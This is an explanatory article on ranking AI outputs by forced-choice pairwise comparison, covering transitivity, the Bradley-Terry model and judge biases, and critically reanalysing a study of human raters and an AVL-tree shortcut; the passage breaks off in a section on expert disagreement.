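# Forced-choice pairwise comparison and transitivity shortcuts for ranking AI outputs

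## Forced choices, transitivity and validity

In forced-choice pairwise comparison, a judge ranks items by looking at two at a time and must choose the better one. For example, a developer might want to rank 100 language model answers to the same request by quality. The judge can be a person or an LLM judge, which is a large language model instructed to compare or score outputs. The most thorough design is a round robin, in which the judge compares every output with every other. This takes n(n - 1)/2 comparisons for n items, or 4,950 for 100 outputs and 19,900 for 200.

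Search trees, sorting algorithms and knockout tournaments all reduce this number by assuming transitivity, which means that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so there is no need to ask about A and C. One can place a new output by comparing it with the middle of the list ranked so far, then with the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Here this takes at most seven comparisons per output and fewer than 700 in all.

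Using transitivity to skip comparisons is worthwhile only if the judge's answers are close to transitive and the resulting ranking reflects quality. A round robin contains all the data needed to check transitivity, but checking quality requires an external standard.

### Forced choice, scores and ties

A forced choice allows only two answers and does not let the judge call the options equal. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone stated his law for paired comparisons in which the observer may not answer "equal". Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker note in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (1995) that practical applications often rule out ties.

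In scoring, by contrast, the judge looks at one output alone and gives it a number or a grade. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) describe the tradeoff between scoring and comparison in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*. Scoring written arguments is slow and different raters tend to give different scores, while comparisons are faster and less demanding. But a comparison makes the rater reduce everything that matters about two texts to one binary choice, and earlier research had identified 15 categories relevant to the quality of reasoning alone.

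Pairwise comparisons also don't measure whether an output is good in absolute terms. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two judges can give identical preferences even though one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. The top output in a ranking of 100 may therefore still be bad. But comparisons can separate items that a judge would have given the same grade.

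A judge who may declare ties has three possible answers. Statisticians have extended the standard models to cover ties, but the counting rules below assume that every comparison has a winner. A forced choice guarantees a winner even when the judge has no real preference, so the answer on close pairs may come from chance or habit. The most important habit here is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the item shown first, or the item shown second, regardless of quality.

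### Judges who never err and judges who do

A cycle is a set of judgments that breaks transitivity, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In a round robin without ties, any longer cycle implies at least one cycle of three, so checking triplets is enough to tell whether any cycles exist.

It is tempting to think of every cycle as a slip. Suppose, though, that a judge rates three outputs on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and always picks the output that wins on two of the three:

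| Output | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A judge can apply a sensible rule correctly and still produce a cycle. Suppose the judge compares outputs on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and chooses the one that is better on at least two of them. If A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity, the judge will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cattelan notes more generally that choices can be systematically intransitive when items have several aspects and different aspects prevail in different comparisons.

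Most judges also err at random. Thurstone started from the observation that a person gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. We therefore need to describe the probability that the judge picks A over B on a given occasion, and transitivity has to become a condition on these probabilities. Such a condition is called stochastic transitivity, and it comes in several strengths.

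Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if the judge picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, the judge also picks A over C at least half the time. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that this condition is enough to define a ranking, possibly with ties.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. Suppose a judge picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If the judge picks A over C 85% of the time, the strong condition holds. At 60%, only the weak condition holds, because A still beats C more than half the time. At 40%, both conditions fail, and repeating the comparisons won't remove the cycle, because the judge's majority answers favor A over B, B over C, and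 C over A.

The gap between the weak and strong conditions can be large. In a small example in *Carrot and Stick* (2024), the outer pair has a probability of 0.6, where strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.9. The difference matters for any shortcut that makes each comparison only once. Under the strong condition, items far apart in the order are easy to tell apart and errors concentrate among neighbours. If only the weak condition holds, the judge can get a comparison between distant items wrong four times in ten.

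Maas and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of cycle by repeating the comparisons. They treat a preference as stable if the judge gives it every time. When stable preferences form a cycle, they recommend re-examining the data or the assumption of transitivity rather than forcing the items into an order.

### How many cycles to expect

Three items make three pairs, each with two possible results, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. In six of them, one item wins twice, another wins once and the third loses both times, which ranks them. In the other two, each item wins once, forming a cycle in one direction or the other. A judge who flips a coin for every comparison therefore produces transitive triplets 75% of the time, so any reported rate of transitivity has to be compared with 75%, not zero.

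Now let the judge have some skill. Assume that there is an underlying order A, B, C, and that each judgment matches it with probability p, independently of the others. A cycle can arise in two ways:

- A over B, B over C, C over A. The judge matches the order twice and errs once, with probability p × p × (1 - p).
- B over A, C over B, A over C. The judge errs twice and matches once, with probability (1 - p) × (1 - p) × p.

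The sum is p(1 - p) × (p + 1 - p), which simplifies to p(1 - p), so the transitive share is 1 - p(1 - p). This share is 91% at p = 0.9 and 79% at p = 0.7. The second figure is only four points above coin flipping, although a judge who is right 70% of the time is considerably more accurate than a coin.

The formula has the same value at p and at 1 - p. A judge who gets 90% of comparisons backwards also scores 91%, and one who gets every comparison backwards is perfectly transitive.

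In a full round robin, the lowest possible transitivity is only slightly below chance. The largest possible number of cyclic triplets among n items is n(n² - 4)/24 when n is even and n(n² - 1)/24 when n is odd. For 100 items, that is 41,650 of 161,700 triplets, or 25.8%, so no judge can be less than about 74% transitive. Some researchers rescale for this reason. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which is one minus the number of cycles divided by the largest possible number, and runs from 0 to 1. For 100 items, the judge with p = 0.7 would score about 0.18 and the judge with p = 0.9 about 0.65. These scores reflect the difference between the two judges better than their transitivity rates of 79% and 91%.

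Using a single p for all pairs is a simplification, since real judges find some pairs easier than others. Pokharel and colleagues analyse an idealised case where items are equally spaced on a scale and errors become less likely as the distance between items grows. The expected number of cycles then grows only in proportion to n, while the number of triplets grows with the cube of n, so the cyclic share falls towards zero. A judge will therefore look more transitive on a set that mixes excellent and terrible outputs than on a set of near-equals, without being any better at judging.

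Position bias can make the share of transitive triplets depend on the order in which outputs are shown. Suppose a judge always picks the output shown first. If the experimenter shuffles each pair, the judge's choices are random, and on average 75% of triplets are transitive. If the experimenter always shows the lower-numbered output first, the lower-numbered output always wins, so every triplet is transitive even though the judge has read nothing. Presenting each pair in both orders exposes the bias, because this judge then contradicts itself on every pair.

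### The Bradley-Terry model

With noisy answers, or with only some of the pairs compared, one needs a way to get from wins and losses to a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a positive strength and sets

probability that i beats j = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j).

If A has strength 6 and B has strength 2, A beats B with probability 6/8, or 75%. If C has strength 1, B beats C with probability 2/3 and A beats C with probability 6/7. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, which multiply to give 6 to 1 for A over C. The model can therefore predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared, using strengths fitted to the existing comparisons.

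The Bradley-Terry model grew out of separate work in psychology and chess. In Thurstone's psychological model, each item makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer picks the item that makes the stronger impression at that moment. The simplest version assumes that the impressions all vary by the same amount and follow a normal distribution, so the chance that one item beats another depends only on the distance between them on a scale. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the chess work to Ernst Zermelo, who published the model's formula in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related. The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve where Thurstone's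 uses a normal one, but the two usually give very similar fits.

Both models assume strong stochastic transitivity. Data that follow the Bradley-Terry model still contain cycles, purely from noise. With strengths of 6, 2 and 1, one triplet in seven is cyclic. But Hamilton and colleagues point out that the two directions of a cycle must be equally likely under the model, so a marked excess of one direction is evidence that the model does not fit. If a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each nine times out of ten, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives the three items equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pair. Someone who saw only the fitted strengths would conclude that the judge could not tell the outputs apart.

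### Consistency, reliability and criterion validity

Consistent choices don't show that a judge is picking the better text. If a judge always picks the longer text, and no two texts are equally long, the choices contain no cycles because lengths can be ranked. The judge also gives the same answer on different days and in either presentation order, and agrees on every pair with any other judge who uses the same rule.

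Consistency here means how free a single set of judgments is of cycles. Reliability means how far repeated judgments, or different judges, give the same result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes two forms of reliability: the stability of one LLM judge over repeated trials under fixed conditions, and the agreement between different judge models on the same items.

Transitivity within a run and agreement between runs do not imply each other. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that picks a random order for each run and answers every comparison according to it. No run contains a cycle, but different runs can disagree. A judge can also give the same answers in every run and still produce a cycle each time.

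For forced choices the chance level of agreement is 50%. If two judges each match the same underlying order with probability p and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 1 - 2p(1 - p). A given amount of random error therefore lowers agreement by twice as much as it lowers the transitive share:

| Chance that a judgment matches the order | Transitive triplets | Agreement between two such judges |
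| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 79% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 82% |

To compare whole rankings, researchers use a rank correlation, a number from -1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For the rankings A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C, five of the six pairs match and one does not, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho squares the number of places each item has moved, so one item far out of place lowers rho more than several small swaps. For the same two rankings, rho is 0.8. Tau and rho cannot be compared directly, so a rho of 0.8 in one experiment does not necessarily show closer agreement than a tau of 0.7 in another.

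Criterion validity is how far a measure agrees with an independent standard, such as whether an answer is correct. To test it for forced choices, one can take pairs with one right and one wrong answer and count how often the judge picks the right one. Guessing gives 50%. The judge who picks the longer text might score 70% on a set where the right answers tend to be longer and 30% on a set where the wrong ones do, yet its choices would be perfectly transitive on both. Pokharel and colleagues concede that their own diagnostics also cannot detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

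Researchers can check a model's choices on a maths problem against an answer key, but no such key exists for whether one reply is more honest or kinder than another. They can use human raters' opinions instead, but those are judgments too, and the raters and the model may both be biased toward long answers.

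## Human raters choosing the better-reasoned argument

Marcoci and colleagues asked teams to solve problems with known solutions and explain their answers. Other people then read the explanations in pairs and had to choose the one that justified its answer better. The researchers compared these choices with the known solutions. They expected accurate answers to come with better arguments, so raters who can recognise good reasoning should usually choose the explanation with the more accurate answer.

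Earlier forced-choice studies of arguments had no answer key. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), annotators read two arguments on the same side of a debate and chose the one they thought most people would prefer. Researchers can use these choices to check whether annotators agree, but not whether the chosen arguments are sound.

Scoring arguments one at a time had also proved unreliable. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, gave 15 raters two hours of training and a detailed rubric adapted from one US intelligence uses to grade reports. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater's scores was only 0.37. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61.

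### How the two studies worked

The project was part of a programme to help groups of analysts write better-reasoned reports, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The researchers invited 4,179 people, and 233 agreed to take part. They formed 18 teams: four with five members, six with ten, four with 15 and four with 21. Half the teams followed a simplified Delphi method, in which members work alone for a day, then see each other's answers and try to reach a consensus. The other teams could talk from the start.

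Each team had 48 hours for 19 problems, but two were accidental repeats, leaving 17 for the analysis. Some problems came from admissions tests for business and law schools. In others, teams had to work out where a photo was taken, predict the next move in a game of checkers or estimate the number of candies in a jar. The teams wrote 279 explanations, which the researchers call rationales. These averaged 162 words and ranged from 3 to 856.

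In one of the problems, 20% of the 100 people in group A have a flying licence, as do 60% of the 100 people in group B. A person drawn at random from all 200 has no licence. How likely is this person to belong to group A? There are 80 people without a licence in group A and 40 in group B, so the answer is 80/120, or 67%. One team gave this argument in a few lines. Another gave a longer, more technical argument using Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, but wrongly got 25% because it put in the numbers for people who do have a licence. Marcoci and colleagues print these two rationales side by side as an example of what raters saw.

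The raters in the first study were 218 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker read a problem and then a series of randomly drawn pairs of rationales for it, and chose the team in each pair that "justified their answer best". The workers did not know how accurate a rationale was or how large a team had written it. Three workers judged each of 1,915 pairs, for a total of about 5,700 judgments.

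The six experts in the second study were five postdoctoral fellows and an advanced PhD student. All had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning and had taught logic. They worked on nine of the 17 problems, with two experts judging each pair. Both studies used a round robin within each problem, so the researchers could later use the same judgments to test a search tree.

The median decision took about 9 seconds for the online workers and 14 seconds for the experts. Nine seconds is too short to read two 162-word texts, but most pairs contained texts the rater had already read in earlier pairs. The first reading took much longer, which is why the averages are 30 and 27 seconds. The speed also means that one rater's judgments are not independent of each other, because someone who has decided that a text is weak will probably vote against it every time it comes up.

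### Choosing the more accurate answer

The online workers, or novices, chose the rationale with the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time. The experts did so 74.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

These percentages leave out all pairs in which both answers were equally accurate, because neither choice could be scored as correct. This removes a lot of data. On one matrix puzzle, 94% of the answers were correct, which means 15 of the 16 rationales had the right answer. The 16 rationales form 120 pairs, but only the 15 pairs that include the wrong answer count toward the accuracy figure.

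If the researchers had kept the other pairs and counted each as a coin flip, the percentages would have moved towards 50%. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it means the study didn't measure how well raters separate a careful argument from a lucky guess when both end in the right answer, which is arguably the purest test of judging reasoning. In the remaining pairs, a rater can succeed without weighing the arguments. The published example shows the answers next to the reasoning, so a rater who works out that the probability is 67% can pick the team that wrote 67%.

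Raters were asked to choose the better justification, and a good justification can end in a wrong answer because of one arithmetic slip. A novice who prefers such a text to a correct answer with no explanation has followed the instructions, but the choice lowers the measured accuracy. An accuracy of 62.2% therefore doesn't mean that raters misjudged the reasoning 38% of the time.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) gives some support to the assumption that good arguments and right answers go together. Its researchers rated arguments for the correct answer higher in quality than arguments for an incorrect one. But the average rating over all the arguments was above 7 out of 10, so the arguments for wrong answers were often good too. People answered the questions most accurately when they saw no arguments.

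Judging by the reliability figures, the raters also seem to share some preferences that have nothing to do with which answer is right. Two novices agreed on a pair 70.58% of the time, and two experts 80.98% of the time. If each pair has a general favourite, which any given novice picks with a probability of at least one half, then 70.58% agreement implies that novices pick the favourite between 71% and 82% of the time, depending on how much the pairs differ in difficulty. For experts the range is 81% to 89%. Both ranges lie above the corresponding accuracy figures, though the comparison is rough because the agreement figures appear to include the pairs of equal accuracy.

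Marcoci and colleagues suspect that many pairs were too close to call and that raters had to guess. They think that a third option, "equally convincing", would have made the raters much more reliable.

### From 36% to 98%

The averages hide very large differences between problems:

| Problem | Correct answers | Novices chose the more accurate | Experts chose the more accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
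| Matrix puzzle | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Critical reasoning 1 | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Integrative reasoning | 74% | 74% | 86% |
| Identifying a document | 17% | 74% | not tested |
| Locating a photo 3 | 57% | 74% | not tested |
| Verbal comprehension 1 | 75% | 69% | 87% |
| Locating a photo 2 | 43% | 68% | not tested |
| Identifying an object | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Locating a photo 1 | 62% | 60% | 65% |
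| Logical reasoning | 61% | 60% | 72% |
| Bayesian reasoning 2 | 51% | 55% | not tested |
| Bayesian reasoning 1 (flying licence) | 7% | 52% | 44% |
| Checkers move | 67% | 52% | not tested |
| Verbal comprehension 2 | 79% | 52% | not tested |
| Candies in a jar | 23% | 51% | not tested |
| Critical reasoning 2 | 86% | 36% | not tested |

The extreme scores depend on very few wrong texts. On the matrix puzzle, three novices judged each of the 15 usable pairs, so 98% means 44 of 45 judgments. All 45 involved the same wrong rationale, so we learn mainly that this one text was easy to reject. On the second critical-reasoning problem, the published percentages fit 11 right answers and two wrong ones. That would make 22 usable pairs and 66 judgments, of which novices got 24 right. One or two persuasive wrong texts could produce a score this low.

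On the business-school admissions question, novices preferred the explanations of teams that had answered correctly only 36% of the time, even though most teams had the right answer. On the other critical-reasoning problem, which tests the same skill, novices scored 87%. Experts, who saw only this problem, scored 96%.

Part of the spread probably comes from how easily a reader can check an answer. Research on group problem-solving describes a "truth wins" effect, in which one person with the right answer can persuade a majority that has it wrong. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, this happens when people share enough concepts for someone to prove an answer correct. *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of the two studies, gives the photo problems as an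 example. Recognising a street in São Paulo takes special knowledge, but anyone can verify the answer once a teammate has sent the Street View link. A rater who sees a good explanation is in a similar position. That may be why novices scored 74% on the document-identification problem, although only 17% of the teams had solved it. They scored 51% on the problem of estimating the candies in a jar, where a rater has no comparable way to check the answer.

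This doesn't explain the flying-licence problem. The correct argument takes three lines and anyone can verify it, yet experts in reasoning scored 44%. Marcoci and colleagues note that only 7% of the answers were correct, which may have made it hard to tell better rationales from worse ones. But the document problem shows that a shortage of correct answers doesn't by itself reduce scores to chance. With so few correct answers, most of the usable pairs must have compared two flawed ones, and how close a flawed answer is to the truth may have little to do with how well it is argued.

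### What the averages can support

Marcoci and colleagues report a standard error of one percentage point for both 62.2% and 74.4%. A standard error describes how far a result would typically move in a new sample. One point is about right for a new set of judgments on the same problems and texts, but much too small for a new set of problems.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when questions in a language model test come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, so treating them as independent gives misleading standard errors. If all the results within each group are the same, each group counts as a single observation. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* makes a related point about psychology experiments. Researchers who want conclusions that hold beyond the items they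 showed have to treat the items as a random sample, just like the participants.

A crude version of this treats each problem in the table above as one observation. The 17 novice scores average 65%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, and the nine expert scores average 81%, with a standard error of 5.7. The 95% confidence intervals are about 57% to 73% for novices and 67% to 94% for experts. Both groups still score above chance, but the uncertainty is far larger than one point.

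Even this calculation treats the 17 problems as a random draw from some larger set, but the researchers chose them to cover different kinds of group task, and chose some kinds more often because they suited online teams. The experts saw one problem from each of nine categories. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that with a single source per category, no statistical method can estimate from the sample how much sources within a category differ. The novices' 87% and 36% on two critical-reasoning problems show that the difference can be large.

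The averages also depend on the counting method. Giving each problem equal weight yields 65% and 81%, as above, while the published 62.2% and 74.4% appear to pool all judgments. Pooling gives more weight to problems with graded answers, because they supply more usable pairs. Sixteen guesses at the location of a photo can all differ in accuracy and supply up to 120 pairs, against 15 for the matrix puzzle. Raters did worse on most of the graded problems. The 2022 conference version used the majority's choice of rationale, averaged over problems, and reported 68% for novices and 78% for experts. Without the flying-licence problem, the experts' figure rises to 82%. All of these figures are valid, so estimates of how often raters recognise the better answer range from 62% to 68% for novices and from 74% to 82% for experts.

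The average supports the claim that, on a similar mix of problems, people who pick the better-justified argument pick the more accurate answer more often than chance. It is a poor predictor for any single new problem, because the novices' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The conference version also concluded that the method could be adapted to topics with no correct solution, but all 17 problems had one, and the method still failed on some. The journal version repeats that the method suits many topics but omits the phrase about topics without a correct solution.

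### Larger teams

Accuracy was one of three criteria. Marcoci and colleagues also expected raters to prefer the work of larger teams, because larger groups usually solve problems better. They registered both predictions in advance. Raters did prefer larger teams when the difference in size was large. Novices chose a rationale from a team of 21 over one from a team of five 82% of the time, and experts did so 85% of the time. Smaller differences had less effect, and experts split almost evenly, at 52%, between teams of 15 and teams of ten.

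These percentages are weaker evidence of validity than those for accuracy, although they are higher and the abstract gives them equal prominence. Team size is a proxy for good reasoning, and the researchers observed that most teams had many idle members, so a team of 21 might have had only a handful of people working. There were also only four teams of 21 and four teams of five, so a single strong or lazy team would affect the results for every problem it worked on.

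The raters' preference for larger teams is hard to interpret because team size could affect their choices in several ways. Larger teams might win because their answers are more accurate, in which case the preference only repeats the accuracy result. They might also win because they write more, which would be evidence of a bias. The preference would count as separate evidence only if larger teams reasoned better in some way that neither accuracy nor length captures.

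For each of 148 rationales from the nine shared problems, the researchers calculated the percentage of comparisons it won. Team size had a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy, but only 0.16 with the experts' winning percentages and 0.18 with the novices'. Larger teams tended to get better answers, but raters noticed only a slight difference in the quality of their reasoning. One would expect a stronger link if raters had been picking up good reasoning that comes with team size.

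These weak correlations are hard to reconcile with the large preferences reported earlier. If the experts' preferences between team sizes applied to a typical set of 18 rationales, rationales from teams of five would win about 29% of their comparisons and rationales from teams of 21 about 66%. This would normally produce a correlation well above 0.16. Marcoci and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

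They use the correlations to argue that larger teams did not produce better-reasoned arguments simply by writing more. Team size had a correlation of 0.33 with word count but was only weakly related to winning. The argument is fair for team size, but it doesn't show that raters ignored length. One could test that by comparing only rationales of similar length. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* did this by pairing arguments whose lengths differed by at most 20%. In this study, rationale lengths varied widely, with a standard deviation of 132 words around a mean of 162.

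### Experts and novices

The remaining criterion is expertise. People trained in reasoning did better than people without that training, as they should if forced choices measure the quality of reasoning.

The published gap of about 12 points between novices (62.2%) and experts (74.4%) is based on different sets of problems. Marcoci and colleagues had picked nine problems to suit the experts' skills, and these were also easier for novices. With each problem weighted equally, novices averaged 71% on those nine and 58% on the other eight. They therefore also compared the two groups on the nine shared problems, using two judgments per pair from each group. Experts chose the more accurate answer 76% of the time and novices 66%.

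The experts' ten-point advantage is still real, but it varied across problems. Experts scored 25 points higher than novices on identifying an object and 18 points higher on one verbal comprehension problem, but 5 points lower on the matrix puzzle and 8 points lower on the flying-licence problem. Specialised knowledge of reasoning doesn't seem to explain this pattern, because a logician's work is closer to calculating probabilities than to identifying an object from clues. With six experts and nine problems, the pattern could also be noise.

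The experts may also have been better at solving the problems. Someone who teaches logic can often work out the answer to a syllogism before reading any rationale, and then vote for the team that got it. This would raise the experts' accuracy even if they had no skill in judging arguments. Neither study separated the two abilities, which could be done by hiding the answers, or by asking raters to solve each problem first and looking at how they judge when their own solution is wrong.

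Marcoci and colleagues count the experts' higher agreement as further support for validity. But people with the same training may agree because they learned to value the same style of argument. On the flying-licence problem, the experts' choices also didn't lead to the more accurate answer.

The experts took longer, so the novices may have been careless. In the conference version, Marcoci and colleagues checked whether novices did better on problems where they typically took more time. They did slightly worse, with a correlation of -0.11 over all the problems and -0.35 over the nine that experts also judged. For experts the correlation was 0.07. These results don't settle whether the novices were careless, because harder problems probably take longer to judge and also produce more mistakes.

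### Predicting the choices from 121 features of the text

Marcoci and colleagues measured 121 features of each of the 148 rationales to see what in the text raters might be responding to when they judge quality. Most features came from a program that counts words in categories such as emotion, memory or money. Others measured "integrative complexity", meaning how far a text recognises different perspectives and connects them. Another came from research on geopolitical forecasting and gives higher scores for words that refer to precedents, averages and comparisons, such as "last", "average" and "than".

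The correlations with accuracy were moderate:

| Measure | Correlation with the accuracy of the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Experts' winning percentage | 0.41 |
| Team size | 0.35 |
| Novices' winning percentage | 0.34 |
| Word count | 0.27 |

The novices' winning percentages took thousands of human judgments to produce, but they are only somewhat more closely related to accuracy than word count is.

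The researchers then trained a model to predict how often a rationale would win. They used LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero, keeping only the most useful features. With 121 features and only 148 texts, ordinary regression could fit the training data almost perfectly but predict poorly on new texts.

In one version of the test, the researchers trained the model on a random selection of rationales and used it to predict the winning percentages of the rest, so the training data included other rationales for the same problems. The predictions had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the actual winning percentages, and they tracked accuracy better than word count did. The researchers take this as a sign that the model captured some real dimension of reasoning quality.

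In the other version, they held back whole problems, so the models had to judge rationales for problems they had never seen. The models struggled to predict accuracy as well as word count did, and the one trained directly on accuracy did worst. The features it had kept included words about ethnicity, words about money and internet slang. Such words might go with right answers on one problem, but it is hard to see why they would on another.

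The model trained on the novices' choices transferred best. It was also the simplest, with just two features: the forecasting measure and a measure of how much a text elaborates its points. The forecasting measure has a correlation of 0.72 with word count, so a model that relies on it may largely be rewarding length rather than good reasoning. LASSO dropped word count, but that doesn't rule this out, since LASSO tends to keep one of two closely related features and discard the other.

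The regression's failure on new problems weakens the claim that it had identified a general ingredient of good reasoning. A feature that predicts winners only among answers to the problems used to fit it might reflect the topic, or wording that successful teams happened to share. The failure doesn't count against the human raters, who read each problem before judging.

Other attempts to predict argument quality have had similar problems. *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (2022) trained models on one collection of arguments and tested them on another. On arguments written by crowd workers, a model trained on other crowd-written arguments reached a correlation of 0.39 with human ratings, while models trained on arguments from online debate sites reached 0.08 and 0.03. The source of the arguments mattered much more than differences in how each collection defined quality.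 LLM judges do not need training on a particular collection, but in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), even the best rankings derived from their pairwise choices correlated only moderately with human rankings.

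## Ranking those arguments with a balanced search tree

Marcoci and colleagues also used the round-robin judgments to test a shortcut. They used an AVL tree to build rankings from only some of the comparisons, then checked how closely these matched the rankings built from all of them. The AVL tree is a data structure named after Georgy Adelson-Velsky and Evgenii Landis, who described it in 1962.

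### Inserting seven outputs

An AVL tree holds one output at each node. Outputs in a node's left branch rank above it, and those in its right branch rank below it. The judge first compares a new output with the one at the top node, called the root. The new output moves left if it is better and right if it is worse. The judge then compares it with the next output on that side, and so on until it reaches an empty place.

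A tree built this way can become lopsided. If outputs arrived in order from worst to best, each one would end up at the far left, and the judge would have to compare each new output with all the earlier ones. The AVL rule prevents this by requiring that the left and right branches below any node differ in height by at most one level. When an insertion breaks the rule, a rotation moves one node up and another down. Rotations change the shape of the tree but not the ranking, so they need no new judgments.

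Suppose a judge who never errs ranks seven outputs, from A (the best) to G (the worst). The outputs arrive in the order F, D, B, A, C, E, G.

1. F becomes the root.
2. The judge prefers D to F, so D goes to the left of F.
3. The judge prefers B to F and then B to D, so B goes to the left of D. F now has two levels on its left and none on its right, which breaks the rule. A rotation makes D the root, with B on its left and F on its right.
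4. The judge prefers A to D and A to B, so A goes to the left of B.
5. The judge prefers C to D but B to C, so C goes to the right of B.
6. The judge prefers D to E but E to F, so E goes to the left of F.
7. The judge prefers D to G and F to G, so G goes to the right of F.

```
        D
      /   \
     B     F
    / \   / \
   A   C E   G
```

Reading the tree from left to right gives the ranking. The judge made 11 comparisons and the tree supplied the other ten by transitivity:

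| | B | C | D | E | F | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | made | inferred | made | inferred | inferred | inferred |
| B | | made | made | inferred | made | inferred |
| C | | | made | inferred | inferred | inferred |
| D | | | | made | made | made |
| E | | | | | made | inferred |
| F | | | | | | made |

Every pair of neighbours in the final ranking is marked "made". This is true of any search tree, because a new output is always compared with the outputs directly above and below it in the ranking so far. The tree therefore skips mostly distant pairs, which tend to be easy to judge, while all the closest pairs still have to be compared.

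The judgments used to build the tree also never contradict each other, because the judge only compares pairs whose order the earlier answers left open. Even a judge who flips a coin for every comparison produces a complete ranking consistent with every flip. So one can't detect an unreliable judge from these comparisons alone, and finding cycles requires additional ones.

### How closely the tree matched the full ranking

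Marcoci and colleagues tested the tree on the nine problems that both novices and experts had judged, with 15 to 18 rationales each. For each group, they made a reference ranking from all pairs and all raters, then used Spearman's rho to compare it with three rankings that used fewer judgments. The first used all pairs but only one randomly chosen rater. The other two used the tree, one with the majority choice at each comparison and one with a randomly chosen rater.

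| Problem | Novices, all pairs, one rater | Novices, tree, three raters | Novices, tree, one rater | Experts, all pairs, one rater | Experts, tree, two raters | Experts, tree, one rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying an object | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Flying licence | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
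| Locating a photo 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Matrix puzzle | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Verbal comprehension 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Integrative reasoning | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Syllogisms | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Critical reasoning 1 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| **Average** | **0.92** | **0.91** | **0.58** | **0.88** | **0.94** | **0.47** |

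The tree came close to the reference ranking when several raters judged each comparison, but often did not when only one did. Random orderings of 16 items give an average rho of zero with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the single-expert trees for syllogisms, the flying licence and the matrix puzzle were hardly distinguishable from random orders. The average rho was 0.47, but values ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, and a developer who builds one tree cannot tell where in that range it falls.

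The good results are less impressive because the trees and the reference rankings used the same ratings. The three-novice tree compares two rationales using the same three votes that the reference ranking used for that pair. The 0.91 therefore measures only what the tree loses by skipping pairs, not how well it would match a ranking by three new raters, which most users would want to know.

The single-rater rankings have a milder version of the same problem, since the rater's own vote is part of the majority. Three people flipping coins would each match their own majority 75% of the time. Two novices agreed on 70.58% of judgments, which implies that all three agreed on about 56% of pairs and that each matched the majority on about 85% on average. A fourth novice would match it less often, so the 0.92 for one novice judging all pairs probably overestimates how well a new novice would do.

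Marcoci and colleagues measured how closely the tree's ranking agreed with the reference ranking, although their abstract describes the savings as coming "with little accuracy loss". They don't report whether the tree still placed the rationales with more accurate answers higher. On the flying-licence problem, the two-expert tree matched the reference at 0.94, but experts picked the more accurate answer only 44% of the time, so the ranking it reproduced had little to do with accuracy.

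### Two experts without a casting vote

Three novices always produce a majority, but two experts can disagree, and they did on 19% of judgments. In the conference version, Marcoci and colleagues count 1,162 pairs for these nine problems, so about 220 pairs had no expert majority.

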